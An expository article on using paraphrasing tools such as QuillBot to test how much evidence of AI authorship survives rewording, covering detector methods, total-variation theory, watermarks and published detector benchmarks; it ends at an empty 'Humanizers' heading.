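# Paraphrasing as a test of whether AI text can be told from human writing

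## What the test measures and how it is set up

A large language model writes by predicting one word after another, which produces text that differs statistically from what people write. Researchers and companies have used that difference to build detectors, programs that score how likely it is that a language model wrote a text. The paraphrasing test measures how much of the difference remains when the wording changes. An experimenter runs texts through a paraphrasing tool, software that rewords a passage and is meant to keep its meaning, and measures how well a classifier separates machine writing from human writing before and after. If paraphrasing removes the evidence of machine authorship, that evidence was in the wording. Any evidence that remains is in the text's structure or content.

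In a simple version of the test, Alsadhan (2026, *Is AI Catching Up to Human Expression?*) had six language models write short English posts, trained a classifier to separate them from posts by people, and then ran both kinds through QuillBot, a popular commercial paraphraser. Alsadhan states that the aim was to understand the linguistic "fingerprints" of human and AI authors, not to test how robust detectors are. In research on attackers, text is also paraphrased, but someone picks or tunes the paraphraser to make the detector fail, so the result reflects the tuning as much as the text.

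### How the main kinds of detector work

Likelihood-based detectors use the probabilities that a language model assigns to each possible next word. In an example from *Glimpse* (2024), a paper that adapts these detectors to proprietary models, the options after "President" include "Joe" at 0.37, "Biden" at 0.24 and "Donald" at 0.11. A model generating text mostly picks high-probability words, while people choose words for their meaning and more often use less probable ones. The simplest detector averages the negative log-probability of the words in a text, which gives the logarithm of the text's perplexity, and treats a low average as a sign of machine writing.

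Perplexity can be a misleading sign of human writing when the subject is odd. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a GPT-4 passage about a capybara who is an astrophysicist. Without the prompt, "capybara" and "astrophysicist" are very improbable in the same sentence, so the passage has high perplexity and is mistaken for human writing. The remedy is to measure how improbable the words are compared with what one should expect at that point in the text.

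Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, do this by comparing each word with the alternatives that the model offers in the same place. Their score is

d = (log p(x) − μ) / σ

where log p(x) is the log-probability of the actual text, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability when one draws every word from the model's own lists instead. Take the "President" list again, and suppose that 28 other words share the remaining 0.28 equally. A word drawn from that list has an average log-probability of about −2.24. "Joe" scores −0.99, well above the average, and "Donald" scores −2.21, which is almost exactly average. A text that takes the "Joe" option again and again builds up a surplus. In Bao and colleagues' data, machine texts typically score around 3 and human texts close to 0. The surplus grows roughly in proportion to the length of the text and σ only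 with its square root, which is one reason why long texts are easier to classify than short ones.

Binoculars, the method of Hans and colleagues, uses two closely related language models. It divides a text's log-perplexity under one model by a "cross-perplexity", which measures how improbable one model's predictions for the same text are under the other. An unusual subject raises both numbers, so the ratio stays about the same. Binoculars labels a text as machine-written if it scores below 0.901, and the capybara passage scores 0.73.

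Neither method trains on examples of AI text. Both compute everything from the exact words, and changing one word also shifts the probabilities of the words after it. Rewording should therefore change their scores a lot, though the direction of the change depends on the rewriter. A clumsy synonym is usually less probable than the word it replaces, but a language model may replace one probable word with another.

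Trained classifiers learn from labelled examples. *DAMAGE* (Masrour, Emi and Spero, 2025) describes how Pangram Labs, which sells a detector, builds its classifier. The team collected human documents from before 2022 and had language models write a "synthetic mirror" of each, on the same topic and at the same length, so that the classifier could not rely on subject matter. It then fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter language model to output a verdict. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-Specific Fine-Tuning for Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2026) used a billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of human text and 1.9 billion of AI text, and its best detector reached 99.6% accuracy per token across 21 models. It is hard to tell from outside whether such a classifier relies on favourite words, paragraph structure or some quirk of the training set. Bao and colleagues note that trained classifiers do worse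 on unfamiliar domains and models.

Since 2026, a much simpler option has also been to ask a frontier model who wrote the text. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon identified 97% of fully AI-written texts, the same share as Pangram's trained detector, and wrongly flagged 0.01% of human-written English texts as AI. The study also had the models judge separately who wrote the prose and who had the ideas. The rewriting test tries to produce a similar separation by experiment.

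Stylometric models, which classify a text by countable properties of its style, are the most transparent family of detectors. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) used 14 of these properties, including vocabulary variety, sentence length, share of punctuation and the evenness of the word-frequency distribution. Its classifier is a logistic regression, which multiplies each standardised feature by a learned weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a probability. Using only these features, it separated AI-generated from human text with over 90% accuracy in most conditions, though accuracy fell to 79% for one model, GPT-OSS 120B. Stylometric models are useful for the rewriting test because an experimenter can look at the features one at a time. For example, a synonym swap may change vocabulary variety but barely affect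 sentence length.

### Paraphrasing tools and humanizers

QuillBot describes its standard mode as one that replaces words with synonyms and rearranges word order. That is a fair summary of what the whole class of tools does to a text: it changes words and phrases, moves clauses around, and sometimes splits or joins sentences. The content usually comes out as it went in, along with the argument and the order of the paragraphs. How far a tool goes varies a good deal. In an audit of 19 rewriting tools, Masrour and colleagues saw some that only swapped synonyms inside otherwise intact sentences and others that reworded whole groups of sentences, adding some and deleting others. The tools built on language models tended to stray further from the source. (The older "word spinners" could be cruder still; some readers in a survey reprinted in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase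 Generation and Detection* (2026) recognised their output by acronyms in lowercase.)

Some researchers write their own paraphraser, but a commercial one has two advantages. The first is realism. QuillBot's *paraphrasing tool* page addresses students and professionals and lists more than five million users of its browser extension, so teachers and editors do encounter text that has gone through it. The second advantage, which matters more for the logic of the test, is that a general paraphraser is built to produce readable rewordings without regard to the detector being tested. If the detector's score still drops, the drop is a side effect of changing the words, which suggests that the signal was at least partly in the wording.

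Using a commercial tool makes the test harder to repeat. The vendor does not document the model behind the tool and can replace it without notice, so a second team that follows the same procedure a year later may be testing different software. Even a careful description can leave gaps. Alsadhan reports using QuillBot's "standard fluency setting" and gives no version, but QuillBot's help page, *What are modes?*, lists Standard and Fluency as separate modes. Usage limits also keep samples small. For these reasons, Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, a benchmark of rewritten texts, did all their rewriting with open-weight models that anyone can download and run again. This is less realistic than using a commercial tool, and they warn against generalising their estimates to proprietary systems.

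Humanizers are a different product from paraphrasers. Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Humanized but Still True?*, define them as tools that rewrite machine-generated text so that detectors classify it as human, and public leaderboards score them on how well they do this. A fall in a detector's score after humanizing is therefore hard to interpret. It may mean that the detector relied on a shallow signal, or that the vendor found and targeted a weakness in that particular detector. Masrour and colleagues list the two kinds of tool separately, with QuillBot and Grammarly among the paraphrasers. The distinction has since blurred, because QuillBot now offers a "Humanizer" mode inside its paraphraser and recommends it for AI-generated drafts. If a recent study reports only "we used QuillBot", readers can't tell which kind of tool it used.

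### Four groups of texts

A full rewriting test needs four groups of texts: human originals, AI originals, and a rewritten version of each.

| Who wrote the source text | Original wording | After the rewriting tool |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Human original | Human rewritten |
| A language model | AI original | AI rewritten |

Comparing the human originals with the AI originals gives the baseline difference between the two kinds of writing before paraphrasing. The central comparison is between the human rewrites and the AI rewrites. The same software produced both, so its effects appear in both groups, and any remaining difference comes from the source texts. Comparing the human originals with their rewrites holds author and content constant, which shows what the tool does to a text. It also shows how often an honest writer who used a paraphraser would risk a false accusation. Comparing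 the AI originals with their rewrites shows how far the tool shifts AI text, and in which direction.

A study that rewrites only the AI text compares human originals with paraphrased AI text. Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) used this setup in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*. It was the right choice for their question, which was whether rewritten AI text still gets caught. But it doesn't cleanly measure how much authorship signal survives paraphrasing, because a classifier can succeed by recognising the paraphraser without using any information about who wrote the source.

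Perrone and Romano built all four groups from 1,800 human texts: news reports, stories and web pages. For each text, four language models each wrote a new text on the same topic, rewrote the human text, and rewrote their own. The researchers describe the design as crossing the origin of the content with the linguistic surface. However, the design does not fully separate the two, because the same instruction led the models to change human texts more than their own (0.60 versus 0.35, where 0 means no edits and 1 means a complete replacement). A difference between the rewritten groups could therefore come from who wrote the source or from how much the model changed it, and Perrone and Romano do not attribute it to origin alone. The AI originals also share only a topic with the human texts, so the two differ in content as well as style.

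Studies disagree about how to label human text that an AI has rewritten. Desai and colleagues count it as AI prose with human ideas, however light the edit, and one of their benchmarks includes edits that change a median of 2% of the words. Pangram's current detector reports AI assistance only above a certain amount of editing. Masrour and colleagues labelled such texts human for training. The rewriting test can avoid this disagreement by keeping these texts as a separate group, but anyone comparing error rates between studies has to check how each study labelled them.

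### Two ways to keep score

The most common summary of a detector's performance is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random AI text scores as more machine-like than a random human text, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. A more practical measure is the detection rate at 1% false positives, which is the share of AI texts the detector catches when its threshold is set to wrongly flag 1% of human texts.

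A detector can have a high AUROC and still detect no AI text at a low false positive rate. Suppose a detector scores 100 human texts and 100 rewritten AI texts. Five of the human texts are stiff, formulaic prose and score higher than every AI text, while the other 95 score lower than every AI text. In a random pair of one human text and one AI text, the AI text has a 95% chance of scoring higher, so the AUROC is 0.95. But if only one of the 100 human texts can be a false positive, the threshold has to be above the second-highest human score. That is above every AI score, so the detection rate is zero.

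Real data follow the same pattern, though less extremely. When Perrone and Romano ran Fast-DetectGPT on AI originals, the AUROC was 0.990 and the detection rate at 1% false positives was 91.2%. On human texts that a model had rewritten, the AUROC fell only to 0.874, but the detection rate fell to 30.8%. Hans and colleagues found that the AUROC often had no correlation with the detection rate below 1% false positives. They test their own detector at 0.01%, and Krishna and colleagues note that even 1% is probably too high for practical use.

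The AUROC and the detection rate are both useful for the rewriting test. The AUROC uses the whole range of scores and picks up a weak signal spread over many texts, which is roughly what is needed to judge whether AI and human writing can be told apart. The detection rate shows whether the signal is useful when a false accusation would do serious harm. It is less stable than the AUROC because it depends on the few highest-scoring human texts. Wang and colleagues had 92 human passages, so a 1% false-positive rate would be less than one text, and they set their threshold at 5%. The choice of human texts used to set the threshold also matters. If rewriting makes human prose look more machine-like, a threshold set on the originals will flag far more than 1% of the rewritten human texts, and a detector can seem to withstand rewriting simply because it now flags human and AI texts alike.

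### Fixed detectors and retrained classifiers

One of the older detectors in Perrone and Romano's comparison had an AUROC of 0.21 on AI originals. This is far worse than guessing, since the detector ranked the human text as more machine-like about four times in five. Reversing its rankings gives an AUROC of 0.79, so the texts were quite separable, but the detector ranked them in the wrong order.

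A detector's score differs from the separability of the texts, which is how well the best possible classifier could tell two groups apart. Theorists measure separability by the total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Because nobody has the best possible classifier, experiments can only put a lower bound on separability, and they use two kinds of instrument to do it.

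A fixed detector is one that experimenters use without training it on rewritten text. It tests whether the cues that worked before rewriting still work afterward. In Alsadhan's experiment, the classifier, apparently trained only on original posts, flagged 95% of the AI posts before rewriting and 34% after. Rewriting also raised the share of human posts that it misclassified as AI from 3% to 12%. Most of the cues it relied on disappeared with the original wording, but some remained, since it still flagged rewritten AI posts nearly three times as often as rewritten human ones. A fixed detector cannot show whether the rewritten posts held other cues that the classifier had never learned to use.

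A classifier retrained on rewritten texts can use whatever signal remains in them, so its results can differ widely from those of a fixed detector. *IdeaLens* (2026) reduced 1,000 documents to outlines and then paraphrased the outlines. Pangram 4, a fixed commercial detector, labelled almost all of the human documents as AI, while a classifier for ideas still separated human from AI documents. Reducing a document to an outline changes it more than a paraphrasing tool changes an essay, so this result shows that a wide gap is possible but doesn't estimate how much signal QuillBot would leave.

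If only the AI texts in the training set have been paraphrased, a retrained classifier will learn to detect the paraphrasing tool. Masrour and colleagues got their best results by rewriting both human and AI documents and labelling each by its origin, so that rewriting did not indicate the label. Length and formatting can also reveal a text's origin. Perrone and Romano's human originals average 297 words and their AI originals 237, and a classifier free to use any signal will use that difference. Wang and colleagues cite work by Voznyuk and Grabovoy in which line breaks alone separated human from machine text in several scientific data sets. A failure to separate the groups is weaker evidence than a success, because it may mean either that no signal is left or that the training set was too small for the classifier to find it.

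### Whether the meaning survives

The test depends on the tool changing the wording while keeping the meaning. Krishna and colleagues define paraphrase loosely, as approximate equivalence, and measure it with a similarity model that turns each passage into a vector and compares the two. To set a threshold, they scored pairs of human translations of the same paragraph from a novel, which averaged 0.76, and unrelated paragraphs from the same book, which scored 0.09. They count a rewrite as keeping the original meaning if it scores above 0.76.

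However, changing one number or dropping a name barely affects a vector similarity score. Wang and colleagues therefore checked the numbers, dates, names and quoted phrases in the output of 11 commercial humanizers. Each tool had altered at least one of these details in 35% to 65% of the documents that contained any. Much of that was rewording inside quotation marks, often of sample phrases that nobody had said. But counting only numbers and names, 10 of the 11 tools still altered something in at least a fifth of the documents. General paraphrasers may well alter fewer details than humanizers do.

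Such damage can bias the test in either direction. Masrour and colleagues found that the worst tools inserted nonsense phrases and invented citations. Gibberish looks human to a likelihood-based detector because it is improbable text, so a falling score may only reflect a broken passage. By contrast, losing detail can make human writing look less human. The frontier models that Desai and colleagues tested treated precise factual and technical detail as a sign of human ideas, so a tool that blurs names and figures would remove some of the evidence that a person wrote the text. Comparing lengths is an easy first check for damage. In Perrone and Romano's benchmark, the rewrites of human texts were a fifth shorter than their sources, despite a high average similarity of 0.89.

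## What probability theory says about rewriting and separability

Comparing any two of the four text groups means comparing two probability distributions, so some results can be proved without running an experiment. One is an upper limit on how well any detector can perform. Probability theory also explains why rewriting only the AI texts can lead to very different results from rewriting both the AI and the human texts.

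### Total variation distance and the best possible detector

Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, pictures human and AI writing as two lotteries over all possible texts. Each lottery gives every text some probability, and a detector sees one drawn text and has to name the lottery. The total variation distance (TV) is half the sum of the differences between the two sets of probabilities:

TV(H, M) = ½ Σ |H(x) − M(x)|

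where H(x) is the probability that the human lottery produces text x, M(x) is the same for the AI lottery, and the sum runs over all texts.

Suppose that the only useful clue in a text is how often a certain marker phrase occurs: never, once or often. The probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for human texts and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 for AI texts. The differences are 0.4, 0 and 0.4, so TV is 0.4. The best possible detector picks the likelier source each time. It answers "human" when the phrase never occurs and "AI" when it occurs often, and it tosses a coin when the phrase occurs once. With equal numbers of human and AI texts, it is right 70% of the time. The general rule is

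best accuracy = (1 + TV) / 2

More training data or a better algorithm can bring a detector closer to this ceiling but never above it. Schnell notes that a detector can be free of errors only if TV is 1, which means the model could never produce text that a person might write.

The formula assumes equal numbers of AI and human texts, which real collections seldom have. Schnell considers a detector that correctly classifies 95% of AI essays and 95% of human essays, applied to 10,000 essays of which 100 are by AI. It flags 95 AI essays and 495 human ones, so most of the essays it flags are human-written, although TV and the detector are the same as before.

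Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, derived a similar ceiling for the AUROC:

AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

The proof uses the fact that TV is also the largest difference any yes-or-no test can produce between the share of AI texts it flags and the share of human texts it flags. So at every threshold, the detection rate is at most the false positive rate plus TV, and it can't exceed 1. On a plot of detection rate against false positive rate, this limit is a line that starts at height TV, rises at 45 degrees and goes flat at 1. The area above the line is a right triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV, so the area below it is 1 − (1 − TV)²/2, which equals the formula.

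For the marker phrase, the ceiling is 0.82, but the best achievable AUROC is 0.76. Sadasivan and colleagues show that some pairs of distributions reach the ceiling, so no tighter formula can hold for every pair. If TV is below 0.2, even the best detector has an AUROC below 0.7. Catching 90% of AI texts at a 1% false positive rate requires a TV of at least 0.89.

Experimenters can use the same inequality to calculate a minimum for TV from a detector's results, because the detection rate minus the false positive rate cannot exceed TV. Ignoring sampling error, Alsadhan's results put TV at 0.92 or more for the original posts (95% minus 3%) and at 0.22 or more after QuillBot rewrote them (34% minus 12%). The best possible classifier would therefore have correctly classified at least 61% of the rewritten posts.

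Sadasivan and colleagues concluded that detection becomes harder as language models improve. This follows only if better models have a smaller TV from human writing, and their evidence for that was weak. They trained small neural networks on artificial three-token sequences and compared the four sizes of GPT-2 after collapsing the vocabulary into five classes. Recent results for unedited text suggest otherwise. Gemini 4 Carbon's results in the benchmark of Desai and colleagues imply a TV of around 0.97 or higher. One likely reason is that companies train chat models to give helpful answers rather than to match the full variety of human prose.

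The bound also faces a technical objection. Software picks its "random" words with a deterministic generator, so a model can produce only a tiny fraction of all possible texts, and its strict TV from human writing is close to 1. Sadasivan and colleagues prove that the bound still holds, with a negligible correction, for any detector that runs in a reasonable time, because no feasible computation could exploit this difference. "The best possible classifier" therefore has to mean the best one that a computer could feasibly run.

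### When one tool rewrites both kinds of text

A paraphrasing tool takes in a text and puts out another, often with some randomness. If the same tool T processes both groups, the outputs can't be further apart than the inputs were:

TV(T(H), T(M)) ≤ TV(H, M)

where T(H) and T(M) are the distributions of the rewritten human and AI texts. This is the data-processing inequality, applied to TV. To see why it holds, imagine a classifier that separates the rewritten texts better than any classifier can separate the originals. Its owner could take an original text, run it through the tool and classify the output. The tool and the classifier together would then separate the originals better than any classifier can, which is a contradiction.

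The total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text stays the same if the tool's changes are reversible, as when it replaces each word with its own unique code word. TV falls when the tool produces the same output from texts that people are more likely to write and texts that models are more likely to write.

The inequality requires that the rewriting tool respond only to the text it is given. It still applies to Perrone and Romano's benchmark, where the tool edited the human texts more heavily, because that editing was a response to the texts themselves. Heavy editing may leave a visible trace in the human rewrites, but it can't make the two groups more separable than the originals were. This guarantee no longer holds if the experimenter uses different settings for the two groups or tells the tool who wrote the source.

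The inequality limits only the best possible classifier, so an existing detector can still score higher after the same tool has rewritten both groups. The tool might turn a subtle difference that the detector had missed into an obvious one that it catches.

### When the tool rewrites only the AI text

If only the AI texts go through the tool, the inequality no longer applies, and TV can go up or down. Two imaginary tools, applied to the marker phrase, show both outcomes.

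Tool A tends to delete the phrase. It turns "once" into "never" half the time. It turns "often" into "never" with probability 0.3 and into "once" with probability 0.4, and leaves it as "often" with probability 0.3. Tool B adds its own phrase, which never occurs in human text, to 80% of the texts it receives and leaves the other 20% unchanged. The texts with the added phrase form a fourth category.

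| Group | Never | Once | Often | Tool B's phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human original | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 |
| AI original | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Human after Tool A | 0.78 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0 |
| AI after Tool A | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Human after Tool B | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.80 |
| AI after Tool B | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

The "never" entry for AI text after Tool A, for example, is 0.2 + (0.5 × 0.3) + (0.3 × 0.5) = 0.50. Comparing the rows in pairs gives these results:

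| Comparison | TV | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Both original | 0.40 | 70% |
| Tool A, only AI text rewritten | 0.10 | 55% |
| Tool A, both rewritten | 0.28 | 64% |
| Tool B, only AI text rewritten | 0.80 | 90% |
| Tool B, both rewritten | 0.08 | 54% |

Much of the author's signal remains after Tool A rewrites both the AI and the human texts. Tool A moves AI texts toward the human originals, but it moves human texts in the same direction, and the two rewritten groups are still 0.28 apart. An experimenter who rewrote only the AI text would find that the best classifier was right just 55% of the time, and might wrongly conclude that almost none of the signal was left.

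Tool A also shows that a fixed detector's accuracy can understate how distinguishable the two groups remain after rewriting. A detector that flags a text only if the phrase occurs often classifies 70% of the originals correctly, but its accuracy drops to 56% after Tool A has rewritten both groups. A classifier retrained on the rewritten texts would flag any text containing the phrase and reach 64%.

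Tool B leads to the opposite mistake. If only the AI texts are rewritten, accuracy rises from 70% to 90% because the classifier can recognise the tool's own phrase. If the human texts are rewritten too, the phrase is equally common in both groups and no longer helps. The original signal then remains only in the 20% of texts that Tool B leaves unchanged, so TV is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. A high score after rewriting may therefore reflect the tool and not the original author. Someone who ran their own essay through Tool B would have an 80% chance of being flagged. Real rewriting tools also leave marks, though usually less obvious ones.

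A one-sided experiment, which rewrites only the AI text, can be misleading. The TV it measures can differ from the TV after rewriting both kinds of text by at most the TV between the human originals and their rewrites. For Tool A that bound is 0.18, which is exactly the gap between 0.10 and 0.28. For Tool B it is 0.80, so an experimenter can learn very little about the author from the one-sided result. A team that has rewritten only AI texts could estimate the bound by rewriting a sample of human texts, but matched experiments, which rewrite both kinds from the start, avoid the problem.

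Rewriting only the human texts can give equally confusing results. Schnell describes a 2023 experiment in which Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English exam. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-written. After ChatGPT enriched the essays' vocabulary, they flagged only 11.6%, even though the essays now contained AI writing, because they relied heavily on predictable wording as a sign of AI.

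Ponde, Das and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Indistinguishability of Human v/s AI Generated Text* that repeated rewriting makes AI text converge toward human text if the process gradually loses all trace of its starting text, leaves human writing almost unchanged and draws on enough human samples.

### How weak signals add up

All the figures so far describe a decision about a single text. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied to Sadasivan and colleagues that a detector often has more to go on, such as many posts from one social media account. With a TV of 0.1, the AUROC for one sample can't exceed about 0.6. But the TV between whole collections of samples grows with their size and approaches 1, provided that the two distributions differ at all. Chakraborty and colleagues give the number of independent samples needed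 as

n = Ω( (1/δ²) · log(1/(1 − ε)) )

where δ is the TV for one sample, ε is the target AUROC, and Ω means "at least on the order of". The formula leaves out a constant, so it can't predict an exact number, but it does show the cost of a weaker signal. If rewriting halves δ, a detector needs about four times as much text.

After Tool A has rewritten both groups, the marker phrase appears in 50% of AI texts and 22% of human texts. A classifier given one text is right 64% of the time. Given ten independent texts from the same source, a classifier that labels them "AI" when at least four contain the phrase is right 83% of the time. With thirty texts and a threshold of eleven, its accuracy is 95%. A tool can therefore remove much of the signal from each text and still leave enough in a large collection to usually identify the source.

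How fast evidence accumulates depends on more than TV. When Tool B rewrites both groups, TV falls from 0.40 to 0.08, a factor of five. Tool B leaves one text in five unchanged, and the detector can identify which ones, so it needs about five times as many texts to get the same evidence as before. The inverse-square formula suggests 25 times as many. That formula describes the case where every text gives only faint evidence of its source, and evidence accumulates more slowly in that case than when clues are rare but decisive.

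Chakraborty and colleagues' experiments support the general trend better than the exact numbers. In samples of about 500 human and 500 GPT-2 passages, they estimated the best possible AUROC from word sequences of different lengths. Their estimate rose from 0.58 for single words to 0.97 for sequences of six. However, few six-word sequences occur twice in samples that small, so two sets of human passages would also look very different by this measure. In another test, a simple classifier had an AUROC of 0.73 with one text and 0.97 with two. If the texts were independent and the scores roughly bell-shaped, a second text should have raised the AUROC only to about 0.81. Building the pairs may have given the classifier more training examples, which would explain part of the gain.

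They also paraphrased machine text and scored it with an older OpenAI detector. Performance fell by about 15% but still improved as the passages got longer. The experiment was one-sided because they left the human text unchanged. But the detector had not been trained on the paraphraser's output, so it was less likely to succeed just by recognising the tool.

Sadasivan and colleagues object that the theorem assumes independent samples, while sentences in a document depend on each other and a teacher can't ask a student for several essays per assignment just to run a detector. Chakraborty and colleagues give a second version of the theorem for dependent sentences. It groups the sentences by topic and adds a term that grows with the number of sentences in each group and with how strongly they depend on each other. Detection remains possible in principle for any TV above zero, but a page of closely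 related sentences gives a detector less evidence than the same number of unrelated ones. The second part of the objection is about how much text is available, which is a practical limit that mathematics can't resolve.

Differences between human writers are a harder problem. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) notes that both theories treat the human and AI distributions as known. Schnell argues that no single distribution of human writing exists, because a schoolchild in an exam, a novelist and a scientist writing in a second language all write differently. More text reduces the error that comes from chance, but it can make a false flag more likely for a person whose habits resemble the model's. Suppose that after Tool A, half of one person's texts contain the marker phrase, the same rate as for AI texts. The classifier above would wrongly flag this person 50% of the time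 with one text, 83% with ten and 95% with thirty.

### Watermarks after paraphrasing

Watermarks provide the clearest demonstration that a signal can survive rewording and build up as a text gets longer. A watermark is a statistical pattern that a developer plants in a model's output, whereas a fingerprint is an unplanted regularity that arises from the way the model writes. In terms of the two lotteries, a watermark moves the AI lottery further from the human one.

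Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, studied a scheme that works token by token. Before the model picks each token, a secret function of the preceding text marks a quarter of the vocabulary as "green", and the software raises the probability of the green tokens. Ordinary text contains about 25% green tokens by chance, and watermarked text contains more. Anyone who has the secret function can count the green tokens and calculate

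z = (g − 0.25 T) / √(0.25 × 0.75 × T)

where g is the number of green tokens and T the total number. A high z means that chance is an unlikely explanation for the count.

Paraphrasing weakens this pattern but seldom erases it, because people and tools reuse names, long words and short phrases from the source. If ε is the relative excess of green tokens that remains, the expected length needed to reach a given z is

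T = 3z² / ε²

The text length needed for detection grows with the inverse square of the excess of green tokens, as in the formula of Chakraborty and colleagues. For a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, the z-score has to be about 4.3. A text of 800 tokens then needs roughly 32% green tokens, instead of the 25% expected by chance. If paraphrasing halves that excess, the text has to be about 3,200 tokens long.

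Kirchenbauer and colleagues had 14 graduate students reword watermarked passages to try to remove the watermark, with a $100 gift certificate as the top prize. The students knew about the watermark, but it was still usually detectable after about 800 tokens at that strict false positive rate. They weakened it more than the paraphrasing models did. After machine paraphrasing, the AUROC was above 0.85 for texts of about 200 tokens and above 0.9 for texts that were originally 600 tokens long. Some of the loss came from shortening, since one of the models sometimes cut a text by more than half, leaving fewer tokens to count.

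These results fit the theory of Sadasivan and colleagues better than they may seem to. One version of their bound compares a tool's rewordings of a passage with people's rewordings of the same passage. If the two are hard to tell apart, a watermark test has to flag both at similar rates. Sadasivan and colleagues present this as a dilemma between missing the tool's output and falsely accusing people. But people's rewordings of a watermarked passage also keep some of the watermark, so flagging both can correctly indicate where the passage came from.

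How well a watermark survives paraphrasing depends on the scheme and the amount of text. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) tested a newer watermark for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. After another language model paraphrased the watermarked texts, the test still caught 34.9% of those from one model and 57.0% of those from the other. It flagged at most 1.1% of unwatermarked texts put through the same paraphraser, so marks left by the paraphraser can't explain the detections.

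Fingerprints may not survive rewriting as well as watermarks. A developer who plants a watermark knows what to count and can calculate the false positive rate from chance alone, without collecting any human writing. Researchers who look for a fingerprint have to learn it from examples, and some people's writing may share it. Their detectors may also gain little from longer passages. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found this when they ran the same attacks against DetectGPT, a likelihood-based detector that compares a text with slightly altered copies of itself. Chakraborty and colleagues proved that the best possible detector would succeed given enough text, but their theorem doesn't provide that detector.

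## Commercial paraphrasing tools tested against existing detectors

In most tests of commercial rewriting tools, researchers run AI texts through a tool and score the output with unmodified detectors, usually without rewriting any human texts. These tests measure how often a detector that a teacher or editor might use would still flag the text, but they are a weaker guide to how much evidence of authorship remains. The results range from almost no loss of detection to almost complete loss, sometimes for the same company's detector.

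### QuillBot and the detectors of 2023

*Testing of detection tools for AI-generated text* (Weber-Wulff, Anohina-Naumeca and colleagues, 2023) reports one of the broadest early tests. Nine researchers each prepared six English documents, for a total of 54. Of each six, the researcher wrote two, one in English and one in another language that was then translated with Google Translate or DeepL. ChatGPT wrote the other four. The researcher left two of these unchanged, edited one by hand and paraphrased one with QuillBot.

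They then gave every document to 14 detectors. The detectors labelled about 21% of the unchanged ChatGPT texts as human or probably human, compared with 52% of the hand-edited texts and 71% of the QuillBot texts. The researchers used fresh prompts for the documents they altered and scored only the altered versions, so these figures don't compare the same texts before and after the changes. The sample was also small, with nine documents of each kind. But 12 of the 14 detectors missed more of the QuillBot texts than of either unchanged set, so the overall direction is clear.

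Neither of the two exceptions is a sign of robustness. The detector Content at Scale never labelled any document as AI. GPTZero flagged eight of the nine QuillBot texts as at least partly AI, but it also flagged three of the nine human texts and six of the nine translations.

The translations are the study's closest equivalent to paraphrased human writing, since software chose their English wording. The average false positive rate was 2% for texts that people wrote in English and 11% for the translated ones. Machine wording therefore made some human texts look like AI to these detectors, which also classified most AI texts as human after QuillBot reworded them.

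Two of the 14 detectors came from companies that gave the researchers special access and knew about the test. One was Turnitin, whose plagiarism checker many universities use. Its detector flagged all 18 unchanged AI texts and no human ones, but it flagged only three of the nine texts paraphrased with QuillBot.

Detectors have since become much better at recognising unaltered AI text. The Decoder reports that when the research organisation Epoch AI tested Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai, each missed at most 0.7% of unaltered AI passages. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 495 human passages, and Originality.ai flagged 19.

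### DeepSeek answers reworded with QuillBot

By 2025, the better detectors also performed well against QuillBot's paraphraser. In *Evaluating the Performance of AI Text Detectors, Few-Shot and Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Alshammari and Rao (2025) took 49 questions that people had answered online between 2011 and 2021, mostly on Quora and Academia Stack Exchange. They had DeepSeek-V3 answer the same questions and used QuillBot to reword its answers. They repeated the test with DeepThink, DeepSeek's reasoning mode, using both QuillBot's paraphraser and its humanizer. The table gives the average AI percentage that the three best detectors assigned.

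| Detector | DeepSeek-V3 | V3, paraphrased | DeepThink | DeepThink, paraphrased | DeepThink, humanized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyleaks | 98.8 | 93.5 | 99.7 | 81.2 | 71 |
| GPTZero | 100 | 92.6 | 94.1 | 82.3 | 52 |
| QuillBot | 98.4 | 95.5 | 95.4 | 84 | 58 |

The figures that Alshammari and Rao call accuracy are average detector scores, not the share of answers that a detector caught. An average of 52 could mean that GPTZero gave about half the answers a score near 100 and the rest a score near 0, or that it scored all of them near 50. The results from the other three detectors provide little evidence about QuillBot. Two of them gave DeepSeek's unaltered answers average scores of 3 and 8, which a paraphraser could hardly lower, and the third's average fell from 67 to 59.

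QuillBot sells a paraphraser, a humanizer and a detector, so it could train the detector on its own tools' output. If it did, the benefit was small, because its detector scored about the same as the others on the paraphrased answers and no better than Copyleaks on the humanized ones.

The same three detectors gave the human answers average scores of 98% to 100% human. But nobody ran those answers through QuillBot, so the high AI scores for the paraphrased DeepSeek answers may reflect either DeepSeek's writing or QuillBot's paraphrasing.

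### Humanizers

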